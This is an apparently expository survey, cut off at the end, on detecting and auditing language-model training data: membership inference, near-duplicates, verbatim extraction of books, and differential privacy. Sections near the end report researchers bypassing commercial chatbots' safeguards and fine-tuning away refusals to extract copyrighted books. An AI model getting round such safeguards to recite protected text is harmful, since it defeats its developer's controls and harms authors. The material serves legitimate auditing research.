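In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested membership inference on the official training recipe of OLMo 2 1B, a model with about 1 billion weights. They repeated its mid-training, a stage of 50 billion tokens that follows the main pretraining. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. The Allen Institute for AI had already released a model trained on the same data in the same order, without the insertions. This model served as the counterfactual for all the insertions together, not for each one separately.

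The main results come from 4,832 pairs of documents that were new to the model, with one document from each pair inserted once into the training data. Training on a document made its tokens about 2% more probable on average, relative to its partner's. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs, so the effect is real, but it is too small and variable to identify most documents. The loss alone had an AUC of 0.519, and Min-K% had an AUC of 0.527. Subtracting the counterfactual model's loss raised the AUC to 0.767, but at a false-positive rate of 1%, this score still detected only 3.8% of the inserted documents.

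If half of the tested documents were present, 79% of this test's flags would be correct. That share would fall to 17% if 5% of the documents were present, and to less than 1% if 0.2% were.

Banaei and colleagues raised the detection rate from 3.8% to 8.8% by allowing for the noise in each document's score, and to 16.5% by setting a separate threshold for each kind of document. The separate thresholds helped mostly because the test then caught 52% of short Stack Exchange posts, though it caught only 5.5% of full scientific papers. Repetition helped much more. For scientific papers, the detection rate rose from 6% with one copy to 41% with four and 79% with eight, although these figures are rough because each is based on only about 100 pairs.

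The auditor also doesn't need the exact counterfactual. Another official run, trained on the same data in a different order, gave an AUC of 0.745. A public checkpoint from before mid-training gave only 0.603.

A document's effect also fades as training continues. Documents inserted near the start of mid-training kept at most about a fifth of their initial effect by the end. The official fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turned the model into a chatbot caused a smaller loss, leaving 89% of the average effect.

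Detection doesn't seem to become reliable in larger models. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods on OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, using texts from pretraining, mid-training and later stages. The old zlib correction reached the best average AUC, 0.68. Detection improved up to 13 billion weights, then leveled off. Texts with curated mathematics were much easier to detect than others. The researchers matched present and absent texts by quality, date and vocabulary but not by difficulty, which may be why zlib did better here than in Banaei and colleagues' experiment, where its AUC was 0.517.

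### Fine-tuning data is easier to detect

*Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) gives several reasons why pretraining data is hard to detect. The model trains on each text only a few times, much of the corpus is redundant, and an auditor can rarely find matching comparison data. The first and third difficulties are smaller for fine-tuning data, because the dataset is small, the developer often trains on it several times, and the original model is often public, which gives the auditor a good reference.

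In *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026) used this to train a detector. They fine-tuned ten models on three datasets each, so they knew which texts were present. Their detector is a small neural network that takes as input 154 numbers for every token, most of them about how the fine-tuned model's predictions differ from the original's. They tested it on combinations of models and datasets that it hadn't trained on. It had an AUC of 0.908 on models of the usual transformer design, and scored higher on three models with quite different designs.

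The table compares results from different stages of training.

| Training stage | Model and texts | AUC | Detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-training, seen once | OLMo 2 1B, mixed documents, with the counterfactual model (Banaei and colleagues) | 0.767 | 3.8% |
| Pretraining | Pythia-6.9B, scientific papers (Niu and colleagues) | 0.755 | 15.6% |
| Fine-tuning | Seven transformer models, average over four datasets (Ilić and colleagues) | 0.908 | 37.5% |
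| Fine-tuning, ten passes | Pythia-2.8B, synthetic educational text (Niu and colleagues) | 0.848 | 15.2% |
| Fine-tuning, two passes | Llama-3.2-3B, medical questions and answers (Niu and colleagues) | 0.970 | 53.5% |

The AUC was higher for fine-tuning in every case, but at a 1% false-positive rate the synthetic text was no easier to detect than the scientific papers. The methods also differ. Niu and colleagues' method uses documents already known to be present or absent to learn how to combine several scores, and an outside auditor may not have any documents known to be present.

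### Why nobody can bound the false-positive rate

In all of these experiments the researchers knew which texts were absent, so they could count false positives. A newspaper that accuses a commercial model's developer of training on its articles can't do that. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed the rank test for canaries, argue that no membership inference test on ordinary text can have a proven false-positive rate for such a model.

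The rate that matters in a dispute is

FPR = Pr[ T(f, x) ∈ S ], where f is drawn from models trained without x

T is the score, such as the loss, and S is the set of scores that lead to an accusation. The text x stays fixed while the model varies. To estimate this rate for the Vatican report, the newspaper would have to train the commercial model many times without the report. The newspaper can't do this because it doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and it couldn't afford the computing anyway.

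What auditors measure in practice is a different probability:

Pr[ T(f, x′) ∈ S ], where x′ is drawn from other texts known to be absent

An auditor can estimate a false positive rate by keeping the model fixed and testing it on other texts that were absent from its training data. Zhang and colleagues show with an artificial example that this rate can differ greatly from the rate for a particular text x across models trained without it. Suppose that these models have a loss of either 0 or 1 on x, with equal probability, and always have a loss of 1 on every other absent text. An auditor who makes an accusation whenever the loss is below 0.5 will find no false positives among the other texts, but will wrongly accuse half of all developers who didn't use x.

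Another problem is that the absent texts are usually newer than the present ones. Articles published after a model's training data was collected are certainly absent, but they also cover later events, often in a different style. WikiMIA, a benchmark for these tests, uses Wikipedia pages from before 2017 as present texts and pages from after 2023 as absent ones, so a method can do well by recognizing the period a page comes from. Banaei and colleagues point to earlier work in which classifiers that did not use the model beat the best published attacks on several such benchmarks. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the present and absent texts, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42.

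Matching the dates more closely helps only in some cases. An auditor could compare articles from the month before the developer's stated cutoff with articles from the month after, but the result would not reliably apply to older articles, which are more likely to have spread across the web and left a trace. The stated cutoff may also be wrong, or the developer may have copied the newspaper's site a year before it, in which case none of the articles from just before the cutoff were in the training data.

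A high membership score can still justify a request for the developer's records. But if the newspaper presents the score as proof, the developer can reply that a model trained without the report might have scored just as high, and the newspaper can't show how unlikely that is. Zhang and colleagues consider canaries, watermarks and the extraction of long passages sounder evidence.

Banaei and colleagues' results suggest that retraining would be a reasonably good substitute for the true counterfactual, since their second official run came close to it. But that run used the same training data, and anyone with enough of the data to repeat the run could usually search it for the disputed text instead.

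### An absent text with near-duplicates

Even an auditor who could retrain at will would have to decide what it means to train "without the Vatican report". The training data could still contain the second website's copy. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu and colleagues test how much this matters by varying two things independently. One is whether the exact item is in the training data. The other is whether its near-duplicate family is, meaning other versions that are similar but not identical. This gives four possible worlds:

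| | Family absent | Family present |
|---|---|---|
| **Item absent** | H₀₀: no version of the report | H₀₁: only the second website's copy |
| **Item present** | H₁₀: only the first website's copy | H₁₁: both copies |

An ordinary membership test compares H₁₀ with H₀₀, and so limits false positives in H₀₀ but not in H₀₁.

Liu and colleagues took 300 articles from CC-News, a collection of news from the web. Of these, 200 had near-duplicates and 100 did not. They measured the similarity of two articles as the number of different five-token sequences the articles share, divided by the number of different sequences in the two combined. All but one of the 200 articles had a near-duplicate with a similarity of at least 0.5. They then fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion weights, 128 times. They chose at random whether each training run included the exact article, and included the near-duplicates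 in half of the runs.

Without the near-duplicates, LiRA was almost perfect. At a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, a positive result was about 62 times as likely for a present article as for an absent one. With the near-duplicates included, the same test flagged 99.70% of the absent articles. A positive result was then equally likely for present and absent articles, so it was no evidence that a particular article was present.

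The 99.70% comes from setting a separate threshold for each article. With one threshold for all articles, the figure was 61%, still far above the intended 1%.

The 100 articles without near-duplicates served as controls. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the test wrongly flagged 1.2% of them, so the error came from the near-duplicates and not from a generally faulty threshold. Other scores had the same problem. At the same nominal rate, Min-K% flagged 97% of absent articles with near-duplicates, and the best of the alternatives flagged 58%. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-2 on Wikipedia passages, where near-duplicates raised the false-positive rate from 1.4% to 81%.

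Removing near-duplicates from the data, as developers routinely do, didn't prevent false positives. Liu and colleagues deleted all families with a similarity of 0.8 or more and fine-tuned the model again, but the less similar versions that remained were enough to cause them. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the test flagged 92% of absent articles whose closest relative had a similarity between 0.5 and 0.7, and 99% of those between 0.7 and 0.8.

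Paraphrases had much less effect. When another language model had rewritten the articles so that almost no run of five words survived, the false-positive rate was 10%, twice the nominal 5%. In this experiment, the test responded mostly to shared wording rather than shared meaning. With heavier fine-tuning, in which models were trained on a set of short news items several times, even paraphrases left a clear trace.

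### Classifiers and language models

Liu and colleagues found that it depends on what the model is trained to do whether the exact item adds anything an auditor could detect when its near-duplicates are already in the training data. The table gives the AUC for telling pairs of worlds apart, with all items scored on a single scale.

| Model and data | Item alone (H₁₀ vs. H₀₀) | Family alone (H₀₁ vs. H₀₀) | Item when family is present (H₁₁ vs. H₀₁) |
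|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Language model, CC-News | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Topic classifier, AG-News | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| Language model, AG-News | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison. Both models are versions of GPT-2 trained on the same news items and the same paraphrases, but one learned to classify an item's topic and the other to predict its words. Near-duplicates can almost completely replace the item for the classifier, because the original adds little once they have taught it the right label. A language model, however, continues to reduce its loss on the exact wording each time it trains on it. In an experiment on Wikipedia passages, a ninth exact copy left a detectable trace even when the training data already contained eight.

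A real auditor could make little use of this remaining trace, because measuring it requires knowing what the family looks like. Liu and colleagues tried giving the auditor part of an eight-member family to include in the reference models. The nominal false-positive rate was 5%, but the actual rate was 70% when the auditor knew one member, 19% with two and 6% with four. Four is half the family, and an auditor would struggle to find half of all the versions of a news story on the web.

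A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem either. At a threshold that only 5% of absent articles with near-duplicates passed, the test detected none of the present articles without near-duplicates.

### What the false-positive rate becomes

In practice some absent items will have near-duplicates in the training data and others won't. If π is the share that do, the overall false-positive rate is

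FPR = (1 − π) × P₀₀ + π × P₀₁

where P₀₀ is the rate without near-duplicates and P₀₁ is the rate with them. Suppose that 30% of a newspaper's absent articles have near-duplicates in the training data. With the rates from CC-News, the false-positive rate is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 99.7%, or about 31%. If only 1% of them do, it is still about 2%, twice what the newspaper believes.

In the earlier example, a newspaper tested 1,000 articles, 10 of which were present, and got about 5 correct flags and 10 wrong ones. At a false-positive rate of 31%, it would get about 300 wrong flags.

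The 99.7% figure doesn't carry over directly to the pretraining of a large model. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on only a few thousand other passages, so both the articles and their near-duplicates left strong traces. In pretraining, one near-duplicate might leave as faint a trace as one exact copy. But the formula holds for any test, and a popular news story may have dozens of near-duplicates, which also make it easier to detect. The texts with the strongest signals may therefore be the ones for which it is hardest to tell which version the developer used.

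### Claiming exposure to the family

Liu and colleagues recommend that auditors who cannot rule out near-duplicates report only that the model was exposed to some version of the item, without saying whether the exact item was present. This weaker claim has good support on CC-News, where models trained on the near-duplicates could be distinguished from models trained on no version with an AUC of 0.98.

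For the Vatican report, the auditor could then say that the model had probably trained on the Associated Press story, but not whose website it came from. The first website would therefore learn little about whether the developer had used its page. Zhang and colleagues' objection still applies to the weaker claim, because testing it also requires comparison articles that resemble the story and have no near-duplicates in the training data.

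### Testing a whole collection

An auditor can test hundreds of articles together instead of just one. In a method called dataset inference, the auditor checks whether the scores of a suspect collection differ from those of similar texts known to be absent from the training data. As with the 100 marked books, effects too small to see in one document can add up.

In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the average difference within a pair was 0.0221 in log-probability per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0309. The standard deviation of the average over n pairs is 0.0309/√n. With 13 pairs it is 0.0086, so the expected difference is about 2.6 standard deviations above zero, and a test with a 5% false-positive rate would detect it about 80% of the time. With the public checkpoint as the reference instead of the counterfactual, the same test needs 87 pairs to reach that detection rate.

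Niu and colleagues built a fuller framework that can test single documents, test a collection, and name suspicious documents within it. They divide each document into passages and compare each passage's score with those of passages known to be absent. They combine the results in a way that gives extra weight to a few very suspicious passages, since a plain average would dilute them. Each document then gets a p-value by comparison with n other documents known to be absent:

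p = (1 + number of comparison documents that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If the document outscores all 99 comparison documents, p is 0.01. This test is close to the rank test for canaries, and gives a similar guarantee provided that the absent documents in the suspect collection are exchangeable with the comparison documents. This means that swapping them would not change the probabilities of the scores. The random draw ensures exchangeability for a canary, but the auditor has to assume it here.

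Niu and colleagues test the whole collection by comparing its distribution of scores with that of the comparison documents and checking whether randomly reshuffling documents between the two groups would produce as large a difference. They identify individual documents with a standard procedure that keeps the expected share of false identifications below a chosen limit, here 10%.

Detecting that a collection contains training data is much easier than identifying which documents were in that data. When half of the scientific papers in a collection were in Pythia's pretraining data, the test detected about 75% of collections of 30 papers and all collections of 100. But it identified fewer than 10% of the individual papers that were present. It identified about 75% of the medical records used in fine-tuning.

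Niu and colleagues also prove a bound for documents that are only approximately exchangeable. If the probability of any outcome differs by at most δ from its value under exact exchangeability, the false-positive rate rises by at most δ. If δ is 0.1, a nominal 5% test could have a false-positive rate of up to 15%. But an auditor of a commercial model cannot directly measure δ.

The difference between the groups being compared can be large. In Banaei and colleagues' experiment, the model improved even on scientific papers that they hadn't inserted, because it had trained on so many others. This improvement was nearly twice the effect of inserting a paper. When they compared 13 absent papers with absent posts from Stack Exchange, the test wrongly classified the papers as present in more than 99.9% of trials. Testing more papers makes this error more likely, because it reduces the random noise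 but not the difference between the groups.

Near-duplicates could cause the same error. If a newspaper mostly prints agency reports that many other websites also carry, a collection test might wrongly indicate that a model had trained on the newspaper's whole archive. The test is more convincing when the texts are original to the publisher and the comparison texts come from the same source, period and genre. Few publishers have many unreleased articles suitable for comparison.

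A negative result is also weak evidence, partly because single exposures leave faint traces. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting data before training, while keeping its meaning, also weakens the signals that current tests rely on. They conclude that these tests are not enough on their own to settle a copyright dispute.

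## Showing that a model has memorized a text

Getting a model to reproduce a long passage is better evidence of memorization than only measuring its loss. A text could plausibly continue in several ways at almost every word, so a model that had never trained on the wording would almost never match it for dozens of tokens. This evidence is only good if the passage is long enough and the prompt didn't reveal it. Failing to extract a text does little to show that the model hasn't memorized it, because a model can memorize a text that nobody manages to extract.

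### Prompting with the start of a passage

The standard extraction test uses 100 consecutive tokens from a text. The auditor gives the model the first 50, called the prefix, and checks whether it continues with the other 50, called the suffix. The simplest version uses greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs the token with the highest probability, and the result is either yes or no.

Fifty tokens are about 37 English words. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested why the length matters. They took 5,000 passages in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, and compared them with 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024, after the training data ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and examined how it continued them.

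The model correctly predicted the next 10 tokens for 7.54% of the present passages and about 1.84% of the absent ones, so about a quarter of the apparent extractions could be lucky predictions. It correctly predicted the next 50 tokens for 37 of the present passages (0.74%) and only one absent passage, which turned out to contain text from the training data. The absent entries were newer, which can distort a comparison of losses, but a difference of a year or two would hardly explain why the model reproduced 37 long passages from the training data and none from outside it.

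The prompt can also produce a false positive. If an auditor writes "Repeat after me" and then quotes the Vatican report, a good chatbot will recite it whether or not the report was in its training data. Other false positives are harder to spot. One published method searches for an unusual prompt that makes the model output a chosen sentence, and counts the sentence as memorized if the prompt is shorter than the sentence. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used this method to get Llama 2 13B to output both a famous quotation from the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training. The method therefore can't show that the model memorized the Gretzky quotation, though it may well have.

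They therefore recommend also running every extraction test on comparable texts that were absent from the training data. An auditor counts a passage as memorized only if it scores higher than nearly all of these texts. Membership inference uses the same ranking to compute a p-value, and both methods assume that the absent texts resemble the disputed one.

### The probability of a whole passage

Greedy decoding hides how close the model came to reciting a passage. Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can lead to a recitation on one attempt and not on the next. If the suffix consists of the tokens w₁ to w₅₀, the probability of getting all of it in one attempt is

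p = Pr(w₁ | prefix) × Pr(w₂ | prefix, w₁) × … × Pr(w₅₀ | prefix, w₁ … w₄₉)

An auditor who can see the model's probabilities can get all 50 factors by running the model once over the full passage, without sampling.

Suppose that a model gives every token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.9. The probability p of generating the whole passage in one attempt is then 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. The chance of seeing the passage at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which reaches one half at about 134 attempts. A probability of 0.3 is still fairly good for a single token out of a vocabulary of many thousands, but if every token has that probability, p is about 7 × 10⁻²⁷, and the chance reaches one half only after about 10²⁶ attempts.

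A longer suffix is also less likely to appear in full. If each token in a 100-token suffix has a probability of 0.9, the model would produce the whole suffix roughly once in 38,000 attempts.

### Two hundred books

The probabilities are easiest to get for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 of these models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used for training.

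The researchers took a 100-token passage starting every 10 characters from the beginning of each book to the end. For *The Great Gatsby*, this gave about 27,000 passages. They used overlapping passages because an outsider doesn't know where the developer cut the book into pieces for training, and a model may recite a sentence from one starting point but not from another. They counted a passage as extracted if the model's probability of reciting it was at least 0.1%, or about once in 1,000 attempts. To reach that, the tokens need an average probability of about 87%. Some passages had much higher probabilities of being recited. Llama 1 30B had about a 35% chance of reciting one quotation from *The Great Gatsby*.

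By this measure, most of the models had not memorized most of the books, in whole or in part. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized a few almost completely, including *1984* and *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The researchers could get it to write out a nearly perfect copy of the entire *Harry Potter* book by giving it only the first few words of the first chapter. An average over many books would have hidden this, and would be of little use to an author who wants to know about one book.

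A threshold of 0.1% is cautious. To find out how much lower it could go, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues paired four books from Books3 with newer books by the same authors, published after Llama 3.1's training data cutoff. They set each pair's threshold at the highest probability that any passage in the newer book reached. They first had to remove quotations from older works, which the model could have learned in training. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, paired with *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

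For the 70B model, the thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, which correspond to average token probabilities of about 0.29 and 0.38. The table gives the share of each older book that passed its threshold.

| Book | Above the threshold | At least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | 31.3% | 28.4% |

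The fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, was also in the training data but showed effectively no memorization. The method's false-positive rate is unknown, because each threshold comes from a single newer book, and another book might have set it higher. A higher threshold probably wouldn't change the results much, since most of the memorized text passes even one 100,000 times as high (last column).

Most of this memorized text will never appear in an output. If a passage has a probability of 10⁻²¹, an auditor would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. At 1,000 attempts per second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. With a more realistic limit of 100,000 attempts, an auditor could extract 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, or 18.7% if each passage may differ from the original by up to five tokens. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues therefore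 suggest calling a passage "extractably memorized" only if it passes the comparison with absent text and somebody could obtain it in a realistic number of attempts.

### Books from commercial models

Developers of commercial chatbots train them to refuse requests for copyrighted text, and often filter their outputs. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether these safeguards work. In August and September 2025 they tried to extract books from four commercial models, mostly choosing books that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized well.

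They first gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue the text exactly. If the answer roughly matched the book's next words, they repeatedly asked for more until the model refused, the model announced the end of the book, or they reached a fixed number of requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the first request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards, which took about 20 times as many attempts for GPT-4.1 as for Claude.

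The researchers then measured how much of the book appeared in the output, counting only long stretches that matched almost word for word. These are the best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Safeguards bypassed first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

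Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract eleven books still under copyright, and most attempts recovered 10% or less of the book, so the *Harry Potter* results were not typical. Claude, however, produced nearly all of two copyrighted books and two older ones. The figures can't be used to rank the models by how much they memorized, because the settings differed between models and a refusal ends the test. GPT-4.1 refused to continue *Harry Potter* after the first chapter, so the test doesn't show how much more of the book it could have recited.

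### The dispute over *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*

If safeguards only hide memorized text, training that weakens them might lead the model to output that text again. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into full prose. They tested the models on 81 copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data. They divided each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words, had GPT-4o summarize each excerpt to about half its length, and asked each fine-tuned model 100 times to write the excerpt from the summary.

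Their main measure is the share of a book's words that fall in runs of five or more words also found in the model's outputs. To avoid counting words copied from the prompt, they removed any five-word run that also appeared in the summary. They report that models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, with single runs of more than 460 words. Extraction also worked when they fine-tuned a model only on novels by Haruki Murakami and tested it on books by other authors. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced an average of 7.36% of a book, and its longest run was 26 words.

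A. Feder Cooper, a lead author of both book studies described above, published a critique after people considering lawsuits asked about the paper. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026), Cooper argues that the coverage figures are not valid evidence of memorization, for these reasons:

- Five words are too few. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could appear in any novel, and the usual minimum is about 37 words. The models also had many chances to hit on such phrases, since they wrote about 100 times as much text as each book contains.
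- The summaries may give away the wording. They keep the names, events and order of the original, so a model could reassemble a short phrase from words in the prompt. Removing runs of five words doesn't catch this if the words were scattered through the summary.
- The paper has no suitable negative control. Cooper wanted the authors to run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training, where any coverage would have to be a false positive.

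Cooper points out that in 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51% although no output reproduced more than 20 words in a row from the excerpt it was meant to reconstruct. Cooper also criticizes the paper for not reporting its costs, and estimates that generating the text with GPT-4o alone cost at least $11,500. The matches are scattered through other text, so anyone assembling them into a book would need a copy of it.

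Cooper accepts that the longest runs are genuine extractions, because a model couldn't piece together 200 consecutive words from a summary. Cooper also agrees that fine-tuning can reveal text a model memorized earlier, and considers it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of such text in the leading models.

The paper's authors don't seem to have published a separate reply, but a version of the paper that differs from the one Cooper quotes addresses some of the objections. It breaks down the covered words by the length of the run they belong to:

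| Length of run | Fine-tuned on Murakami, tested on other authors | Fine-tuned and tested on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

This supports Cooper's first objection. Average coverage was 48.5% in the Murakami experiment, but runs of at least 50 words made up only about 3% of the average book. When the fine-tuning and test books had the same author, these runs made up less than 1%. The share was much higher for a few books. For GPT-4o, runs of more than 50 words covered 68.9% of *Coraline* and 43.6% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*.

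The same version estimates how much coverage arises by chance. Two unrelated books share runs that cover 0.9% of the first book on average. Outputs that a model wrote for one book covered 11.1% of an unrelated one. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues conclude that their results reflect real memorization, because average coverage was 35.2% even in the weaker experiment. But in this control the model never saw a summary of the book it was scored against, so the control can't measure how much the summaries revealed.

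They also checked whether summaries that shared more with the original led to longer matches, and found almost no correlation. Because that check uses only the longest match for each excerpt, it helps show that the long runs are memorized, which Cooper already accepts, but provides little evidence about the short ones that make up most of the coverage. Without a test on books newer than the models, nobody can tell how much of the 85–90% is memorization.

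The paper's evidence that safeguards hide memorized text is stronger. Llama 3.1 405B is available in versions from before and after the training that turns it into a chatbot. The original model produced runs of up to 2,680 words from the tested books and reached 92% coverage. The chatbot's coverage fell to between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning on Murakami raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%. These percentages have the same weaknesses as the others, but a run of 2,680 words can't be a coincidence.

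### Reciting a text that was not in the corpus

Even a long recitation doesn't show which copy the model learned from. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues argue that the models probably trained on complete pirated books. They searched for the longest runs from each book in two collections of web text totaling more than 8 trillion tokens, and about 90% of the runs longer than 150 words were missing. When they ignored differences in capitalization and punctuation, though, only about 13% were. So most of the long passages were on the web in slightly altered form, and a model could have learned them from there. All but one of the 81 books were also in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirated collection. Developers could therefore have obtained complete copies, but this doesn't show that they used them.

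Models can also recite text after researchers have deleted every exact copy of it from the corpus. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues found this when they retrained models without certain sequences. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated the experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* while training a model with 1.5 billion weights on 210 billion tokens. The model completed 74.4% of the test sequences word for word, although its training data contained no exact copies of them. Many of these sequences were software licenses and other standard texts, which exist in numerous slightly different versions.

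Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also produced this effect on purpose by fine-tuning models on datasets built to share no run of n tokens with a chosen passage. The models still learned to complete the passage. In one version, the datasets contained many fragments of the passage, each shorter than n tokens. A developer could therefore search its corpus for runs of n tokens from a passage, truthfully report that it found none, and still have a model that reproduces the passage.

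Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues argue that such results are not a reason to distrust extraction. They count a near-duplicate as the same text, so in their view a model that trained on one has memorized the text in the ordinary sense. The two groups disagree more about what "in the training data" should mean than about the facts. As with membership inference, a long recitation can be strong evidence that a model trained on some version of the Vatican story without being evidence that it trained on a particular website's copy.

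Near-duplicates can also make a text look less memorized than it is, because the comparison models trained without it still learn it from the other versions. Meeus and colleagues used sets of five near-identical records, each with a 50% chance of being in any model's training data. Of the models trained without a given version, 15 out of 16 had therefore trained on at least one of the other four.

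An auditor who can measure the influence of every training item can detect this problem. Unique records had on average 9.1 times as much influence on themselves as the next most influential item had on them. For records with near-duplicates, the ratio was only 1.3. Meeus and colleagues then looked for low ratios in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. Among pictures with above-average memorization, the one with the lowest ratio had an influence of 0.6680 on itself, and a nearly identical picture had an influence of 0.6681 on it. Finding this pair required 1,000 trained models. The result suggests that an auditor should remove the whole family of near-duplicates when measuring how well a model has memorized a text.

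### When loss and extraction disagree

Loss and extraction can give conflicting results even without near-duplicates. Che and colleagues use two opposite cases to prove that neither measure limits the other.

A model can clearly have memorized a text that nobody can extract. Suppose that training raises the probability of each token in a 50-token passage from 0.2 to 0.4. The loss falls by about 0.69 per token, which an auditor with a good counterfactual model could easily measure. But the probability of the whole passage is still only about 10⁻²⁰, so sampling will practically never produce it. In their proof, Che and colleagues make the true tokens no more probable than several false ones, so an attacker can't recover the text by always choosing the most probable token either. They also trained a model with 410 million weights to behave this way. A loss test perfectly distinguished the planted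 texts from others, but 16 guesses per text recovered only one text in 16.

In the opposite case, a model outputs a text in full in some unusual context, but otherwise predicts the text no better than a model that never trained on it. Loss-based tests then miss the memorization, and so does an extraction test that prompts the model with the text's opening words. The auditor would have to find the right context, and there are too many possible prompts to try them all.

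This blind spot is smaller in fine-tuned models than in the proof. When Che and colleagues hid secrets of one or two tokens in this way, the best of the common loss-based tests detected 8% to 23% of them at a 5% false-positive rate, although the right prompt recovered all of them. With secrets of 16 tokens, the same tests detected at least 94%. LiRA, which compares the model with others trained for the purpose, detected the secrets at every length. It failed only when the researchers also changed how the model was served to users, so that the secret wasn't in the weights.

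Hidden text of this kind matters most when a developer has a reason to conceal what its model can recite. But memorized text can be hard to extract even when no one has tried to hide it. More than half of *The Da Vinci Code* was memorized, for example, but could not practically be extracted. An auditor should therefore report the loss and the extraction result separately, and say which prompts the extraction test used.

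### What differential privacy guarantees

Although neither measure limits the other, a developer can limit both by changing how it trains the model. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that no single training document can have much effect on the result. Developers usually achieve it by capping each example's effect on an update and adding random noise. A training procedure A has this guarantee with strength ε if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one document and any set O of possible models,

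Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ O]

A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee. If ε is 0, the document has no effect. If ε is 1, including the document can make any outcome at most 2.72 times as likely.

Che and colleagues show that this limits counterfactual memorization to tanh(ε/2) for any score between 0 and 1. To see where this comes from, let a be the probability that the model passes some test when trained with the document, and b the probability when trained without it. The guarantee requires that a ≤ e^ε × b. It applies equally to failing the test, so 1 − b ≤ e^ε × (1 − a). The difference a − b is largest when both limits are reached exactly, which gives a = e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and b = 1/(e^ε + 1). The difference is then

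(e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1) = tanh(ε/2)

If ε is 1, a is 0.73, b is 0.27 and the cap is 0.46, which is a loose limit. The Vatican report had a memorization score of 0.165 in models trained without that guarantee, and a developer would need an ε of about 0.33 or less to rule out a score that high. At an ε of 4, the cap is 0.96, which rules out almost no scores.

The cap also rises if the document occurs more than once. With an ε of 1, it is 0.63 for two copies and 0.98 for eight. The guarantee protects each document separately, so it offers much less protection to a news story that dozens of websites have copied.

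Memorization can be much lower than the cap. Che and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 410 million weights on planted texts that occurred up to eight times. Without differential privacy, the memorization score rose from 0.007 for one copy to 0.552 for eight. With differential privacy, the score never exceeded 0.006, even at an ε of 16, and they could not extract any of the texts.

For extraction, the limit depends on how easily somebody could guess the text without the model. If the best guess would be right with probability κ, the chance of extracting the text is at most e^ε × κ. With an ε of 1, an attacker who had a one-in-a-million chance of guessing a secret would have less than a three-in-a-million chance of extracting it. But a text that an attacker could guess 30% of the time has almost no protection. In a test with an ε of 4, guessing alone recovered 32.1% of the more predictable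 planted texts, although the model itself revealed none of them. An auditor who recovered one of those texts would not have shown that the model had memorized it or that the developer's privacy guarantee was false.

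## Estimating how training data changed behavior

Suppose a chatbot is unusually sympathetic to popes who resign, and an auditor suspects that training on the Vatican report caused this. The auditor has to find out how the chatbot would have answered if the developer had left the report out of the training data. Proof that the model memorized the report wouldn't show this.

### Retraining without the item

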